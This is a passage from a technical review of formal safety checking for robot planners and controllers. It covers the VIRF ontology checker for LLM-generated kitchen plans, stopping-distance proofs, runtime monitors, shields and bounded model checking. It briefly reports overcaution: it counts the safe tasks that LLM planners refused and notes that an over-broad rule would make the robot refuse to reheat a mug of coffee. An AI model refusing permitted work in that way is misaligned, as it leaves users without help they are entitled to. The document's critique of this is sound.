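In VIRF, a system by Wu and colleagues, a language model writes a plan and Pellet, a reasoner for OWL 2 DL, checks it. Wu and colleagues rejected Prolog because it assumes a closed world and may never stop. They also argue that Prolog finds only the dangers that someone has written a query for, while OWL recognises any situation that fits a definition. This last argument is weak, because somebody has to write the OWL definition too, and the two Datalog rules above would catch any metal pot in any running microwave.

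They rejected SWRL because it is undecidable and because its rules draw consequences without defining what a hazard is. However, only unrestricted SWRL is undecidable. They rejected OWL 2 EL because it lacks "or", "only" and counting, but these limits matter less for detecting hazards than they seem to. For example, "a tool is hazardous if it is sharp or hot" can be split into two rules, one for sharp tools and one for hot ones, and OWL 2 EL can express both. The lack of "only" matters more, as discussed below.

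VIRF defines its forbidden states as classes, which it calls Unsafe State Concepts. In the notation of description logic, where ⊓ means "and" and ∃ means "some", the one for the microwave is roughly

UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(∃hasMaterial.Metal)

Other definitions cover bread on a hot burner, any action of throwing, and handling an object that the robot has not yet located. The checking algorithm works like this:

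1. Copy the description of the scene.
2. Take the next action and test its preconditions. If one fails, return "unsafe".
3. Apply the action's effects to the copy.
4. Run the reasoner on the copy together with the ontology.
5. If the reasoner has placed anything in an unsafe class, return "unsafe" and the facts responsible.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2. When no actions are left, return "safe".

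Wu and colleagues work through a plan with seven actions: find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it, put the pot in, close it, and turn it on. The microwave is initially closed, and the description omits the pot's material. The ontology contains the general fact that pots are metal.

The first six actions pass. After the fifth, the copy records that the pot is in the microwave, but the microwave is off, so nothing fits the definition. The seventh action turns the microwave on. The reasoner infers that the pot inside is metal from the general fact that pots are metal. It then places the microwave in the class UnsafeMicrowaveUsage, and the checker rejects the plan at step seven. The planner receives a report with the facts that caused the problem. In a similar example about heating soup, the planner changes the plan so that the soup is poured into a glass bowl and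 heated in that.

The example also shows how easily a reasoner can miss an inference. Putting the pot in the microwave adds the fact that the pot's *location* is the microwave, but the definition requires the microwave to *contain* the pot. The reasoner needs an axiom that links the two relations. Without it, the microwave never enters the unsafe class and the algorithm returns "safe".

A checker can also make mistakes when it applies an action's effects. In an example by Borgwardt and colleagues, a robot moves block 1 from block 2 to block 3. The program deletes the fact "block 1 is on block 2", but the description contains only the more specific fact "block 1 is on top of block 2", stored under another name, so the general fact still follows. Deleting the specific fact would also lose the information that block 2 is a block, because nothing else implies it. Their update method removes every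 fact that would imply the deleted one, keeps the information that would otherwise be lost, and removes whatever contradicts the new facts. A plan checker needs something similar, or its description of the world will be wrong after a few steps.

### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator, using 210 tasks in 28 kitchens. They first corrected the benchmark, for instance by relabelling tasks that put whole potatoes in a microwave as unsafe, because steam can make the potatoes explode. People had also checked the scene descriptions by hand.

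The paper reports 114 axioms in the ontology. A language model drafted 124 candidate axioms from about 40 safety documents. In two days, three experts accepted 92 of them, some after editing. Another nine axioms describe actions, and the other 13 are handwritten common-sense rules, although the appendix lists 30 handwritten rules.

The main planner was Gemini 2.5, an older model. The table gives percentages. "Hazardous plans" are final plans with at least one unsafe action.

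| Method | Hazardous plans | Goals achieved | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 32.7 | 16.5 |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6 | 57.3 | 28.6 | 18.9 |
| Planner with all rules in its prompt | 0.9 | 70.5 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Step-by-step planner with all rules in its prompt | 1.2 | 67.0 | 12.4 | 22.7 |
| Step-by-step planner with one VIRF report | 0.0 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
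| VIRF, rejecting without reasons | 0.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 | 33.0 |
| VIRF, document rules only | 11.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
| VIRF, handwritten rules only | 1.0 | 70.4 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Full VIRF | 0.0 | 77.3 | 12.1 | 20.2 |

The full VIRF system produced plans for 12.1% of the unsafe tasks, which it should have refused outright, but none of its plans was hazardous. Presumably those plans avoided the danger, as in the glass bowl example.

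The planner clearly does better when it is told why a plan was rejected. When VIRF rejected plans without explanation, the planner gave up on a third of the safe tasks and achieved 63.4% of its goals, compared with 77.3% when it received reports. A single report gave almost all of this benefit, with fewer refusals. That comparison slightly favors the single report, because Wu and colleagues supplied it for exactly the tasks the planner had failed before.

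There is less evidence that formal checking is better than a good prompt. A planner with the rules in its prompt produced 0.9% hazardous plans, which is at most two plans out of 210. The prompt-only planners also seem to have worked without the hand-corrected scene description, so part of VIRF's lead may come from better information. VIRF's result of zero hazardous plans also depends on the planner, since the full system still ended up with 1.3% hazardous plans when it used a weaker one, Qwen-72B.

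The 92 rules from safety documents barely helped on their own, with 11.0% of plans hazardous compared with 11.9% without a checker. The handwritten rules brought this down to 1.0%. According to Wu and colleagues, about 45% of the benchmark's hazards are simple actions such as throwing, breaking, dirtying and dropping things. The first four handwritten rules forbid exactly those four actions, and a list of banned verbs would forbid them too. So the benchmark hardly tests the part of VIRF that needs an expressive logic.

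Some refusals probably also come from overly broad rules. One handwritten rule classes any microwave that contains a mug or cup as dangerous, whatever the mug is made of and even if the microwave is off, so the robot would refuse to reheat a mug of coffee.

### When the reasoner finds nothing

The last step of VIRF's algorithm returns "safe" if the reasoner has found no hazard. Under an open-world logic, failing to find a hazard doesn't show that there is none. If the description doesn't state what a bowl is made of, the reasoner can't infer either that the bowl is metal or that it isn't, so it reports no hazard and the checker approves the plan. The final step treats whatever the reasoner could not prove as false, as Prolog does, even though VIRF deliberately uses an open-world logic.

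Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that without a suitable axiom the system could not infer that putting a cat in a microwave is unsafe. Their answer is to collect enough general rules, such as one against putting living things in microwaves. This helps with missing rules but not with missing facts about the scene.

For those, VIRF has a rule that makes a running microwave unsafe if it contains an object of *unknown material*. The vision model that describes the scene can enter "unknown" as an object's material, which triggers the rule. This is sensible, because it turns missing information into a fact that the reasoner can use. But if the model leaves the entry out, or labels a steel bowl as ceramic, the rule doesn't fire. The rule also covers only one property in one appliance. A designer would need a similar rule for every property that any hazard depends on, such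 as whether a liquid is flammable or a plate is hot.

VIRF asks the user questions in a branch of its main loop that handles the verdict "unknown". However, the detailed checking algorithm returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so it is unclear how the main loop could reach that branch. Wu and colleagues did test the behaviour in three altered scenes. They made a plate both plastic and metallic, set the contents of a spray bottle to "unknown", and removed the knife from a task that needed one. The system never went ahead with a hazardous plan. But a contradiction, an explicit "unknown" and a missing tool are all easy for a program to detect, and none of the scenes simply left out the fact that made an object dangerous.

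A stricter checker would run two queries. Let K be the ontology and the current scene, and let U(m) be the statement that microwave m is unsafe. The symbol ⊨ means "implies".

- If K ⊨ U(m), the verdict is "unsafe".
- If K ⊨ ¬U(m), the verdict is "safe".
- If neither holds, the verdict is "unknown".

Both queries always terminate in OWL 2 DL, so the check still terminates with the extra verdict. Getting any "safe" verdicts is harder. Suppose the microwave contains a glass bowl. To prove that the microwave contains no metal, the reasoner needs facts stating that the bowl is made only of glass, without a metal rim, and that the microwave contains nothing else. Neither fact follows from a list of objects the camera detected, because in an open world the list may be incomplete.

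Someone has to add statements such as "this microwave contains *only* this bowl", and only after the robot has inspected the inside thoroughly. OWL 2 EL can't express "only", so the extra expressive power of OWL 2 DL is more useful for proving that a kitchen is safe than for detecting that it is unsafe. VIRF uses it mainly to detect unsafe states. A stricter version of VIRF would answer "unknown" more often and complete fewer tasks. The size of the drop would depend mostly on how much the robot can see.

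### Decidable does not mean fast

A decidable language guarantees that a query ends, but the query may still take a long time. VIRF's reasoner takes 1 to 2 seconds for each step of a plan, which is about 99% of the checking time. The checker first computes the scene after every action, which is quick, and then reasons about all the scenes in parallel, so a whole plan often takes about 3 seconds. The results also list a "verification latency" of 25.5 seconds per plan. This probably includes the language model's own time, because the same column lists 15.2 seconds for the planner without any checker.

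Three seconds is acceptable for a robot that reasons before it starts cooking, but the figure comes from small scenes and 114 axioms. Wu and colleagues reduce the reasoner's work by loading only the rules that a task needs. However, the published algorithm sets no time limit on the reasoner, so if a new scene is hard to reason about, the robot will wait just as it would for Prolog.

John and Koopmann measured how often a full OWL 2 DL reasoner causes such waits. They combined a planner with the reasoner HermiT and ran it on 116 planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. In their method, HermiT works out before planning starts which minimal combinations of changeable facts imply each condition the planner may need to check. If a robot has two hands, for example, its hands are full when it holds blocks A and B, or A and C, or B and C. The method writes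 these combinations into the PDDL model, so the planner never has to call the reasoner.

The simplest version solved 46 problems and the best one solved 78. In a group of 20 robot problems, even the best version solved only 4, because so many combinations of facts contradicted each other. An older method that handles only the simpler *Horn* ontologies, which rule out conclusions of the form "A or B", solved all 20.

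John and Koopmann's method, which uses the richer language, beat the Horn method in two of the four groups that both could handle. In an underwater inspection task, its planner examined about 140,000 states a second, compared with 9,000 for the Horn method. In two groups HermiT finished its part every time, and the timeouts happened in the planner. John and Koopmann found no connection between the complexity of the axioms and the number of problems solved. A designer therefore can't predict the speed from the choice of language and has to measure it on the robot's own ontology. The precomputed combinations also apply only to the objects that existed when HermiT ran, so HermiT has to run again if someone brings a new pan into the kitchen.

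### An endless supply of crates

The languages above get their guarantee by limiting what rules can say, and the finite models also need a fixed list of objects. A fixed list is awkward for a warehouse where new crates arrive every day for years. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, allow infinitely many objects but limit how many the robot has to keep track of at once. The situation calculus is a logic for describing how actions change the world. A theory in it is *bounded* if, for some number b, each changeable relation holds for fewer than b combinations of objects in every situation the actions can lead to.

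Their main example is a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage places. A crate can arrive only if the dock is empty, a robot can move a crate only to an empty place, and crates leave only from the dock. The robot may handle any number of crates over time, but the building never holds more than k + 1 at once.

An example with two shelves and a dock shows why this makes verification decidable. None of the rules mentions a particular crate, so it makes no difference whether the dock holds crate 17 or crate 90,000. Only which of the three places are full matters, and that gives 2³ = 8 patterns. If some crates are flammable, each place can be empty, hold an ordinary crate or hold a flammable one, which gives 3³ = 27 patterns. A checker can go through them all to determine whether a flammable crate can ever end up on the shelf next to the heater, and the result holds for every crate that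 will ever arrive.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this works for all bounded theories and for a large class of questions about what can happen over time. For example, a crate at the dock can always leave in the next step. A crate on a shelf can't always do so, because the warehouse may be full, but it can always leave its shelf within two steps, by moving to the dock after the crate there is shipped. The logic can track a particular crate only while it is in the warehouse, so it can't express that a shipped crate may one day come back. Verification is EXPTIME-complete, which means it takes exponential time in the worst case.

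They give three ways to obtain a bound:

- **Block actions that would exceed it.** A camera with room for 100 photos refuses to take another. The real machine has to refuse as well. If lorries keep unloading when the model's warehouse is full, a proof about the model tells us nothing about the building.
- **Use only actions that add no more than they remove.** Moving a block takes it from one place and puts it in another, so the number of positions to remember stays the same.
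- **Let facts fade.** The robot forgets where an object is after a fixed number of steps unless it sees the object again. This suits a busy building, but a forgotten box is still there to bump into. The checker must treat its position as unknown, and a closed-world checker would treat the box as gone.

The method doesn't support arithmetic. The delivery cart's lap counter stores only one number at a time, but adding 1 requires an infinite table that pairs every number with the next one. This rules out the lap counter and most models with batteries or distances, unless the designer replaces the numbers with a few levels such as "low" and "full".

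Bounded theories also work for robots that run programs with loops. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reviews what is decidable for programs in Golog, a robot programming language based on the situation calculus, and bounded theories are among the cases where verification always ends. The review also notes that for programs that act on uncertain beliefs, checking properties that involve probabilities is undecidable even when the effects of actions are very simple.

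## Proving the hard part before the robot runs

Bounded theories get their guarantee by leaving out arithmetic, but proving that a cart will stop before it reaches a wall requires arithmetic on distances and speeds. An engineer can do this proof at design time, when there are days to spend on each type of robot and an expert can help. If the proof has the right form, the robot only has to evaluate a fixed formula in each control cycle, which takes the same short time however long the plan is.

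### The distance a cart needs to stop

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves that wheeled robots with a certain kind of controller never hit an obstacle, however long they drive. The robot is modeled as a loop that can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the controller brakes, keeps the robot still if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve if a safety condition holds. The robot then moves for at most ε seconds before the next decision.

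The safety condition is easiest to derive for a straight line. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, s the speed, b the braking power and A the maximum acceleration. Braking from speed s takes s/b seconds at an average speed of s/2, so the cart needs s²/2b metres to stop. But if it decides to accelerate now, it may not get to change its mind for ε seconds. By then it has covered εs + Aε²/2 metres and its speed is s + Aε, so it needs more room to brake. It may accelerate only if

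d > εs + Aε²/2 + (s + Aε)²/2b

Suppose a cart is moving towards an obstacle at 2 metres per second. It accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates, it can travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 m/s before its next decision, and it then needs another 1.10 metres to stop. So it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 1.31 metres away.

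The model is based on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method for avoiding obstacles. That algorithm requires only the distance s²/2b, which is 1 metre here. At 1.1 metres from an obstacle, it would let the cart keep its speed for another cycle, even though the cart would need 1.2 metres in total to stop. The algorithm leaves out reaction time, and the proof shows how much distance that adds. Reaction time includes computing time, so a slower safety check means the cart must keep a larger distance.

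### Why the condition holds forever

The proof needs an invariant. "The distance is greater than 0" won't do, because a cart that is one centimetre from the wall at full speed satisfies it and then crashes. Mitsch and colleagues use a stronger condition, that the cart always has room to brake:

d > s²/2b

Call the difference d − s²/2b the margin. The controller has three options, and each of them keeps the margin above zero:

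- **Braking.** The distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate s. The braking distance s²/2b shrinks at rate 2s·b/2b, which is also s. The margin therefore stays exactly the same.
- **Standing still.** Neither number changes.
- **Accelerating.** The safety condition guarantees that the cart would still have room to brake after ε seconds at full acceleration. If the cycle is shorter, it has even more room.

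The cart starts at rest at some distance from the obstacle, so the margin is initially positive. Every cycle keeps it positive, and a positive margin means that the cart hasn't hit anything. This argument covers a patrol of any length because the controller can always brake, and braking is always safe.

Real robots also steer, which makes the proof harder. Arithmetic with sines and cosines is undecidable, so Mitsch and colleagues describe the robot's direction with two extra variables and state how these change over time. They avoid computing the exact curve by proving that the robot stays inside a square around its last position. This leaves only ordinary arithmetic with real numbers, which is decidable, though often slow. The shortcut causes some false alarms, because measuring with squares instead of circles can overstate the distance needed by a factor of up to √2.

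The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof. It can search for an invariant automatically, but if it doesn't find one, a person has to supply it. The proof uses symbols for A, b and ε instead of specific numbers, so it also covers a cart with better brakes.

### When the obstacles move too

No robot can avoid every collision, since a forklift can drive into a parked cart. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several kinds of safety. *Static safety* means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. *Passive safety* means no obstacle and robot ever touch while the robot is moving. *Passive friendly safety* means the robot also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop.

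Passive safety requires the cart to keep enough distance for the obstacle to approach at its top speed V until the cart has stopped. Passive friendly safety adds the distance the obstacle needs to stop, which depends on the obstacle's reaction time τ and braking power bₒ. The last column below uses the same cart, with a forklift as the obstacle that has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking power of 1 m/s².

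| Kind of safety | Distance needed before accelerating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | εs + Aε²/2 + (s + Aε)²/2b | 1.31 m |
| Passive | The same, plus V × (ε + (s + Aε)/b) | 3.03 m |
| Passive friendly | The same as passive, plus V²/2bₒ + τV | 4.91 m |

A cart can be passively safe and still stop just around a blind corner, where the forklift can't avoid crushing it. With passive friendly safety, the forklift can always stop in time, but the cart must keep almost five metres away, which could make it useless in a narrow corridor. The proof of passive friendly safety has an extra part showing that the forklift can stop in the space it has.

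Passive safety can also require silly behaviour. If another vehicle comes up close behind the robot, the robot has to stop, even if driving on would increase the distance. Mitsch and colleagues address this with a fourth kind of safety, *passive orientation safety*, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it can be expected to see. This fourth kind needed its own model and proof.

### Turning the proof into a monitor

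All these theorems are about a simple controller in a model. A real robot may run a neural network or thousands of lines of code updated every week. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, address this by treating the real controller's decisions as suggestions. A small program called a *monitor* compares each suggestion with the proved model. If the model allows it, the robot carries it out; otherwise the robot brakes as hard as it can. In this design, known as Simplex, only the monitor and the braking have to be correct.

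They illustrate it with a toy robot that can set its speed instantly. The model allows two choices when the destination is d metres away. The robot may stop, or it may drive at any speed v up to V if d is at least T × V, where T is the longest time between decisions. It can't overshoot, since it covers at most T × V metres in one cycle. The monitor for this model only has to test whether

v = 0, or (0 ≤ v ≤ V and d ≥ TV)

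The formula has no loop and a processor can evaluate it almost instantly, but it raises false alarms. For example, with V = 2 m/s and T = 0.1 seconds, the monitor rejects a speed of 1 m/s at a distance of 0.15 metres, although the robot would travel only 0.1 metres before its next decision.

Two tools automate the step from proof to robot. ModelPlex derives the monitor's formula from the proved model, and VeriPhy turns the formula into machine code and proves that the translation is correct. That proof covers rounding, which could otherwise make the monitor accept a distance slightly under 0.2 metres. The monitor also checks whether the robot moves as the model predicts. If the robot slides on an oil patch, the monitor can detect the mismatch, but the guarantee no longer holds.

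Bohrer and colleagues then applied the method to a vehicle that accelerates and steers. Its plan is a series of waypoints, each with a position, the curvature of the path and a range of permitted speeds. The vehicle is safe if it stays within a given tolerance of the path and obeys the speed limits at the waypoints. The proof covers any list of waypoints, so a new delivery route doesn't need a new proof. However, the proof assumes perfect sensors. It also doesn't show that the route is free of obstacles, so the vehicle could follow the path accurately and still hit something.

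They also proved that the vehicle can always reach its next waypoint, which rules out a monitor that stays safe by rejecting every suggestion.

Bohrer and colleagues ran their experiments in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics other people had written. They tried several standard controllers, including one that switches between extreme commands and one that corrects in proportion to the error. The controllers stayed within the tolerance, although the simulated car moved less ideally than the one in the model. But the more aggressively a controller drove, the more often it broke the model's assumptions. A builder can make the controller drive more gently or allow a wider tolerance, but a wider tolerance requires the planner to find wider free lanes. The simulator results are good evidence that the model isn't hopelessly idealised, but they don't show how a particular cart behaves on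 a wet warehouse floor.

### Shields

Mitsch and colleagues had to find the condition d > s²/2b by reasoning about braking. If a model has finitely many states, a program can find such a condition by working backwards from the forbidden states.

Suppose the delivery cart serves a row of ten doors, with its charger at position 0. Moving to the next door uses one unit of charge, and so does waiting. The battery holds 13 units, and running out anywhere except at the charger is forbidden. A cart at door 5 with 4 units left is still working, but it is doomed. The program finds all such states like this:

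1. Start with the forbidden states, which are the ones with no charge at doors 1 to 10.
2. Add every state in which each available action can lead into the set. Door 2 with one unit joins the set, because whatever the cart does, it uses its last unit away from the charger.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new state joins.

This has to end, because there are only 11 × 14 = 154 states. The finished set contains every state in which the charge is lower than the door number. Suppose the cart is at door 5 with 6 units, and its planner proposes going on to door 6. The cart would arrive with 5 units and need 6 to get back. A program that only checked whether the next state was forbidden would approve this move. A *shield* checks the next state against the whole set, so it replaces the move with one that keeps the cart outside the set, such as going back to door 4.

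In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in plain language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older language model, translates an order such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode which feet touch the ground, the gait, one of 16 speeds, the direction of turning, and whether to crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including terrain, slope, wind and battery level. Rules can then, for example, limit the speed to 3 on slippery ground or forbid galloping on a slope above 8.

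Such fixed-length strings of bits are called *bitvectors*. Rodríguez and Sánchez use them because a string of 17 bits has only 131,072 possible values, which makes constructing the shield decidable. They could have written the rules in single bits, but those rules would be hard to read and the method would not scale well. With bitvectors, a designer can treat four bits as a number and write "speed ≤ 3".

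To construct the shield, the program treats the task as a game against the surroundings, which may turn slippery or steep at the worst moment. The shield is a small machine with memory, so it can also enforce rules about sequences, such as slowing down after a sprint. Constructing it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, with a further exponential factor for the number of bits. Rodríguez and Sánchez say construction stays practical for short bitvectors like theirs, but they report no construction times, so it's hard to judge how many more rules the method could handle.

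While the robot runs, the shield only looks up an entry in a table and sometimes computes a replacement action. This took 0.095 milliseconds on average, in a control cycle of 20 milliseconds. That figure is much easier to believe than the 3.58 milliseconds the paper lists for each translation by the language model, which seems far too fast for a model of that size.

Each of four robot variants ran 120 scenarios of 20 simulated seconds. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the orders and 560 times when a language model did. With the shield, there were no violations. This is a good test of the software, but any correct shield would score zero because it enforces the same rules that define a violation. It would be more informative to know whether the robots fell over less often. In a separate test with odd orders such as "Show us how nervous you are", Rodríguez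 and Sánchez counted 104 instability events without the shield, but they give no count with it.

In that test, the shield changed about 7% of the actions, and the average speed level dropped from about 11 to 7. The language model that planned for itself also improved when it received explanations of the corrections. In longer runs, it repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. One of the example rules assumes that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator has the same limit. The slope might change by more than that when a real robot steps off a kerb.

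### When the unsafe region is too large to store

The battery example has 154 states, but realistic tasks can have too many for any computer to list. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, faced this problem while testing learned policies, which are neural networks that choose an action for each state. They call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding the forbidden states from there. The *unsafe region*, the set of all such states, therefore depends only on the task, not on the policy being tested.

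The region helps to find where a policy went wrong. If the cart runs flat at door 9, the mistake was the earlier move that took it from a safe state to an unsafe one, after which nothing could have saved it. Schmalz and Jain call such a move a *fault*, and developers can use faults to repair the policy.

Working backwards from the forbidden states takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but in the tasks studied, the forbidden states alone were so numerous that the program ran out of memory while listing them. A compressed representation of the set fitted into memory at first, then grew too large after a few backward steps.

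So the iPI algorithm checks the safety of one state at a time, working forwards. It follows a candidate policy from that state and considers every possible outcome of each action. If an action can lead to a state already marked unsafe, it tries another. If no action is left, it marks the current state unsafe too. It makes repeated passes until one meets no unsafe state, which proves the starting state safe, or until it marks the starting state unsafe. At best, it examines only the few states that a safe policy visits.

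An older algorithm, TarjanSafe, also works forwards but may examine the same state many times. In an example with 30 layers, it has to follow about a billion paths through only 62 states. iPI's running time is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions.

The benchmarks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, following a car and balancing a pendulum. The largest had up to 80 whole-number variables with values of up to 70, which can give more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. Schmalz and Jain report that iPI decided almost all the problems within one second, for both safe and unsafe states. TarjanSafe was about as fast on most tasks but fell far behind on safe states in a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, where a bird has to avoid obstacles forever.

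These results come from tasks in which a safe cycle or an inescapable danger is usually nearby, and checking a task without either nearby could take much longer. Deciding whether individual states are safe also doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because it may fail on an untested path. A complete shield would prevent such failures, but the set of states it needs is too large to store for these tasks.

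### What needs a new proof

If the warehouse buys a faster forklift, the cart's owner only has to enter a larger V, and the old proof still applies. But Mitsch and colleagues assume that the robot only drives forwards, so their basic model doesn't cover a cart that reverses out of a dead end. It also doesn't cover a cart with a trailer that swings out in curves, and a box that falls off a shelf may exceed the model's speed limit for obstacles. In each case, someone has to change the model and prove the theorem again.

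A shield needs less human effort because the program can construct a new one whenever the rules change, but the designer still has to encode the new situation. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that a two-legged robot would need new encodings for its foot contacts, gaits and stability. No shield exists if the surroundings can force the robot to break a rule whatever it does.

This makes design-time proof a good choice for a cart that does the same job for years. It is much less suitable for a kitchen robot that gets unfamiliar objects and instructions every day. A proof about how the arm moves would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that the robot never puts a metal pot in the microwave.

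### Proofs written by language models

A new proof used to require mainly an expert's time, and there is now good evidence that language models can reduce how much is needed. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5, an older model, to KeYmaera X, the prover used for the ground robots. GPT-5 proposes a proof, the prover checks it and reports where it fails, and GPT-5 summarizes the lessons so far before trying again. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false theorem, because the prover checks every step.

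The prover was tested with GPT-5 on five difficult systems: a train with air brakes, a coolant system for a nuclear power plant, a chemical reaction, an electrical oscillator, and a forest whose managers have to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. The prover's existing automation solved none of them. With GPT-5 it solved all five, but only two without the summaries. A human expert had once taken three days to complete the coolant proof. Two separate attempts with GPT-5 took 47 and 40 minutes, and each cost less than $7.

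In the forest example, GPT-5 had to find an invariant that holds for an unlimited number of years. Its solution adds just enough animals to reach the point where the two populations balance, and it proved that the populations stay at that point. Engineers traditionally needed an expert for this step.

Kabra and colleagues also had GPT-5 work out the conditions under which the controller can act safely, which a monitor needs. GPT-5 succeeded in four of the five cases, but five systems is a small sample, and people had already written the models.

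Verification of ordinary software has made similar progress. Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote specifications and over 1,200 machine-checked theorems for three existing codebases, with almost no human work. The agents found bugs in a drone autopilot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of the processor and operating system.

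*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reported in May that verified code was still so expensive that companies rarely used it in production. The results from October suggest this is changing quickly, at least for companies with access to strong models.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the models more accurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the stopping-distance proof supports it. At 2.1 m/s, the cart needs 1.10 metres to stop if its braking deceleration, b, is 2 m/s². If a wet floor halves b, the cart needs 2.21 metres, and a monitor still using the old value will let it drive into the wall. A language model could redo the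 proof for the new value in minutes, but the proof already covers every b, and someone still has to measure the brakes on a wet floor to find the right one.

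## Limiting how many steps ahead the check looks

A kitchen robot that gets a new instruction every few minutes needs a safety check that works on plans nobody foresaw. The most direct way to make this check terminate is to fix its horizon, which is how many steps or seconds ahead it looks.

The standard way to limit a check to a number of steps is *bounded model checking*, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) introduced. It turns the question "can a forbidden state occur within k steps?" into one logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Many earlier tools instead stored sets of states as compressed diagrams, which could usually handle hundreds of variables but grew too large for bigger systems.

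### One formula for all the runs

Let s₀, s₁, …, sₖ be the states at successive steps. I(s₀) means that s₀ is a permitted starting state, T(s, s′) that one step can lead from s to s′, and F(s) that s is forbidden. The formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [F(s₀) ∨ F(s₁) ∨ … ∨ F(sₖ)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If the solver finds values that satisfy it, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, no run reaches a forbidden state within k steps.

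For the delivery cart on its open-ended patrol without a charger, the unknowns are the charges c₀ to cₖ. The formula requires the first charge to be 13, each later charge to be 1 lower than the one before, and at least one charge to be 0. With k = 12, the charges run from 13 down to 1, so the formula has no solution. With k = 13, the solver returns the charges from 13 down to 0.

The cart has only one possible run, so a simulation would work just as well. A solver is more useful when there are many runs. A plan of forty actions with three possible outcomes each has far too many runs to follow one by one, but its formula contains only forty copies of T. The solver can often rule out large groups of runs at once, for example every run in which the gripper jams at step 3. In the worst case it still takes exponential time.

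Forty steps cover that plan completely, but a plan with a loop has no such natural limit.

### How many steps are enough

Suppose the cart now has a charger. If its charge is exactly 3, it recharges to 13. Otherwise it runs a lap. The charge falls from 13 to 3 in ten steps and then returns to 13, so a check with k = 10 covers every state the cart can reach and proves that the patrol is safe forever.

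Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call such a number a *completeness threshold*. If a model has no counterexample up to that length, it has none at all. In this report's terms, a bounded check that reaches the threshold can soundly return "safe" instead of "safe for k steps". *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) points out that "soundness threshold" would be a better name. It also extends the idea from steps to inputs. For some programs, checking a limited set of inputs is enough because every relevant case already occurs among them.

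The smallest threshold is 0 for a safe model, so finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether the model is safe. Tools therefore use an upper bound, and two common ones are the *diameter* and the *recurrence diameter*. The diameter is the number of steps it takes to reach the state farthest from the start by a shortest route. A cart that starts in the corner of a 10 × 10 grid of squares can reach any square in at most 18 moves, so the diameter is 18, and checking 18 steps is enough to find any forbidden square. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest route that never repeats a state. Here it is 99, because the cart can visit all 100 squares without repeating one.

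The diameter gives a much shorter check than the recurrence diameter, but it is harder to compute because the solver has to show that no shorter route exists. For the recurrence diameter, the solver only has to look for longer and longer paths without repeated states. Either number can be very large, since a path in a model with a million states may have to go through most of them before it reaches the forbidden one. Clarke and colleagues show that the standard method can therefore take doubly exponential time, because the formula can grow exponentially and solving it can take time exponential in its size.

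### Proving safety with k-induction

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a method that can often stop much earlier. It is now known as *k-induction* and has two parts:

1. **Base case.** The first k states of every run are allowed.
2. **Induction step.** Whenever k allowed states follow one another, the next state is allowed too.

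Together, the base case and the induction step prove that no run ever reaches a forbidden state. With k = 1, this is the ordinary proof by invariant. The induction step is harder to satisfy than it looks because it covers every sequence of states that obeys the transition rules, including sequences the robot could never go through.

Take the cart with the new rule and the condition "the charge is at least 1". The base case holds for small k, since the first charges are 13, 12 and 11. The induction step goes as follows:

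- **k = 1 fails.** A cart with charge 1 runs a lap and ends at 0.
- **k = 2 fails.** The charges 2 and 1 are both allowed, and 0 follows.
- **k = 3 succeeds.** A counterexample would need three allowed charges followed by 0. The last two would have to be 2 and 1, so some charge would have to lead to 2. Only a lap from 3 could do that, but at 3 the cart recharges.

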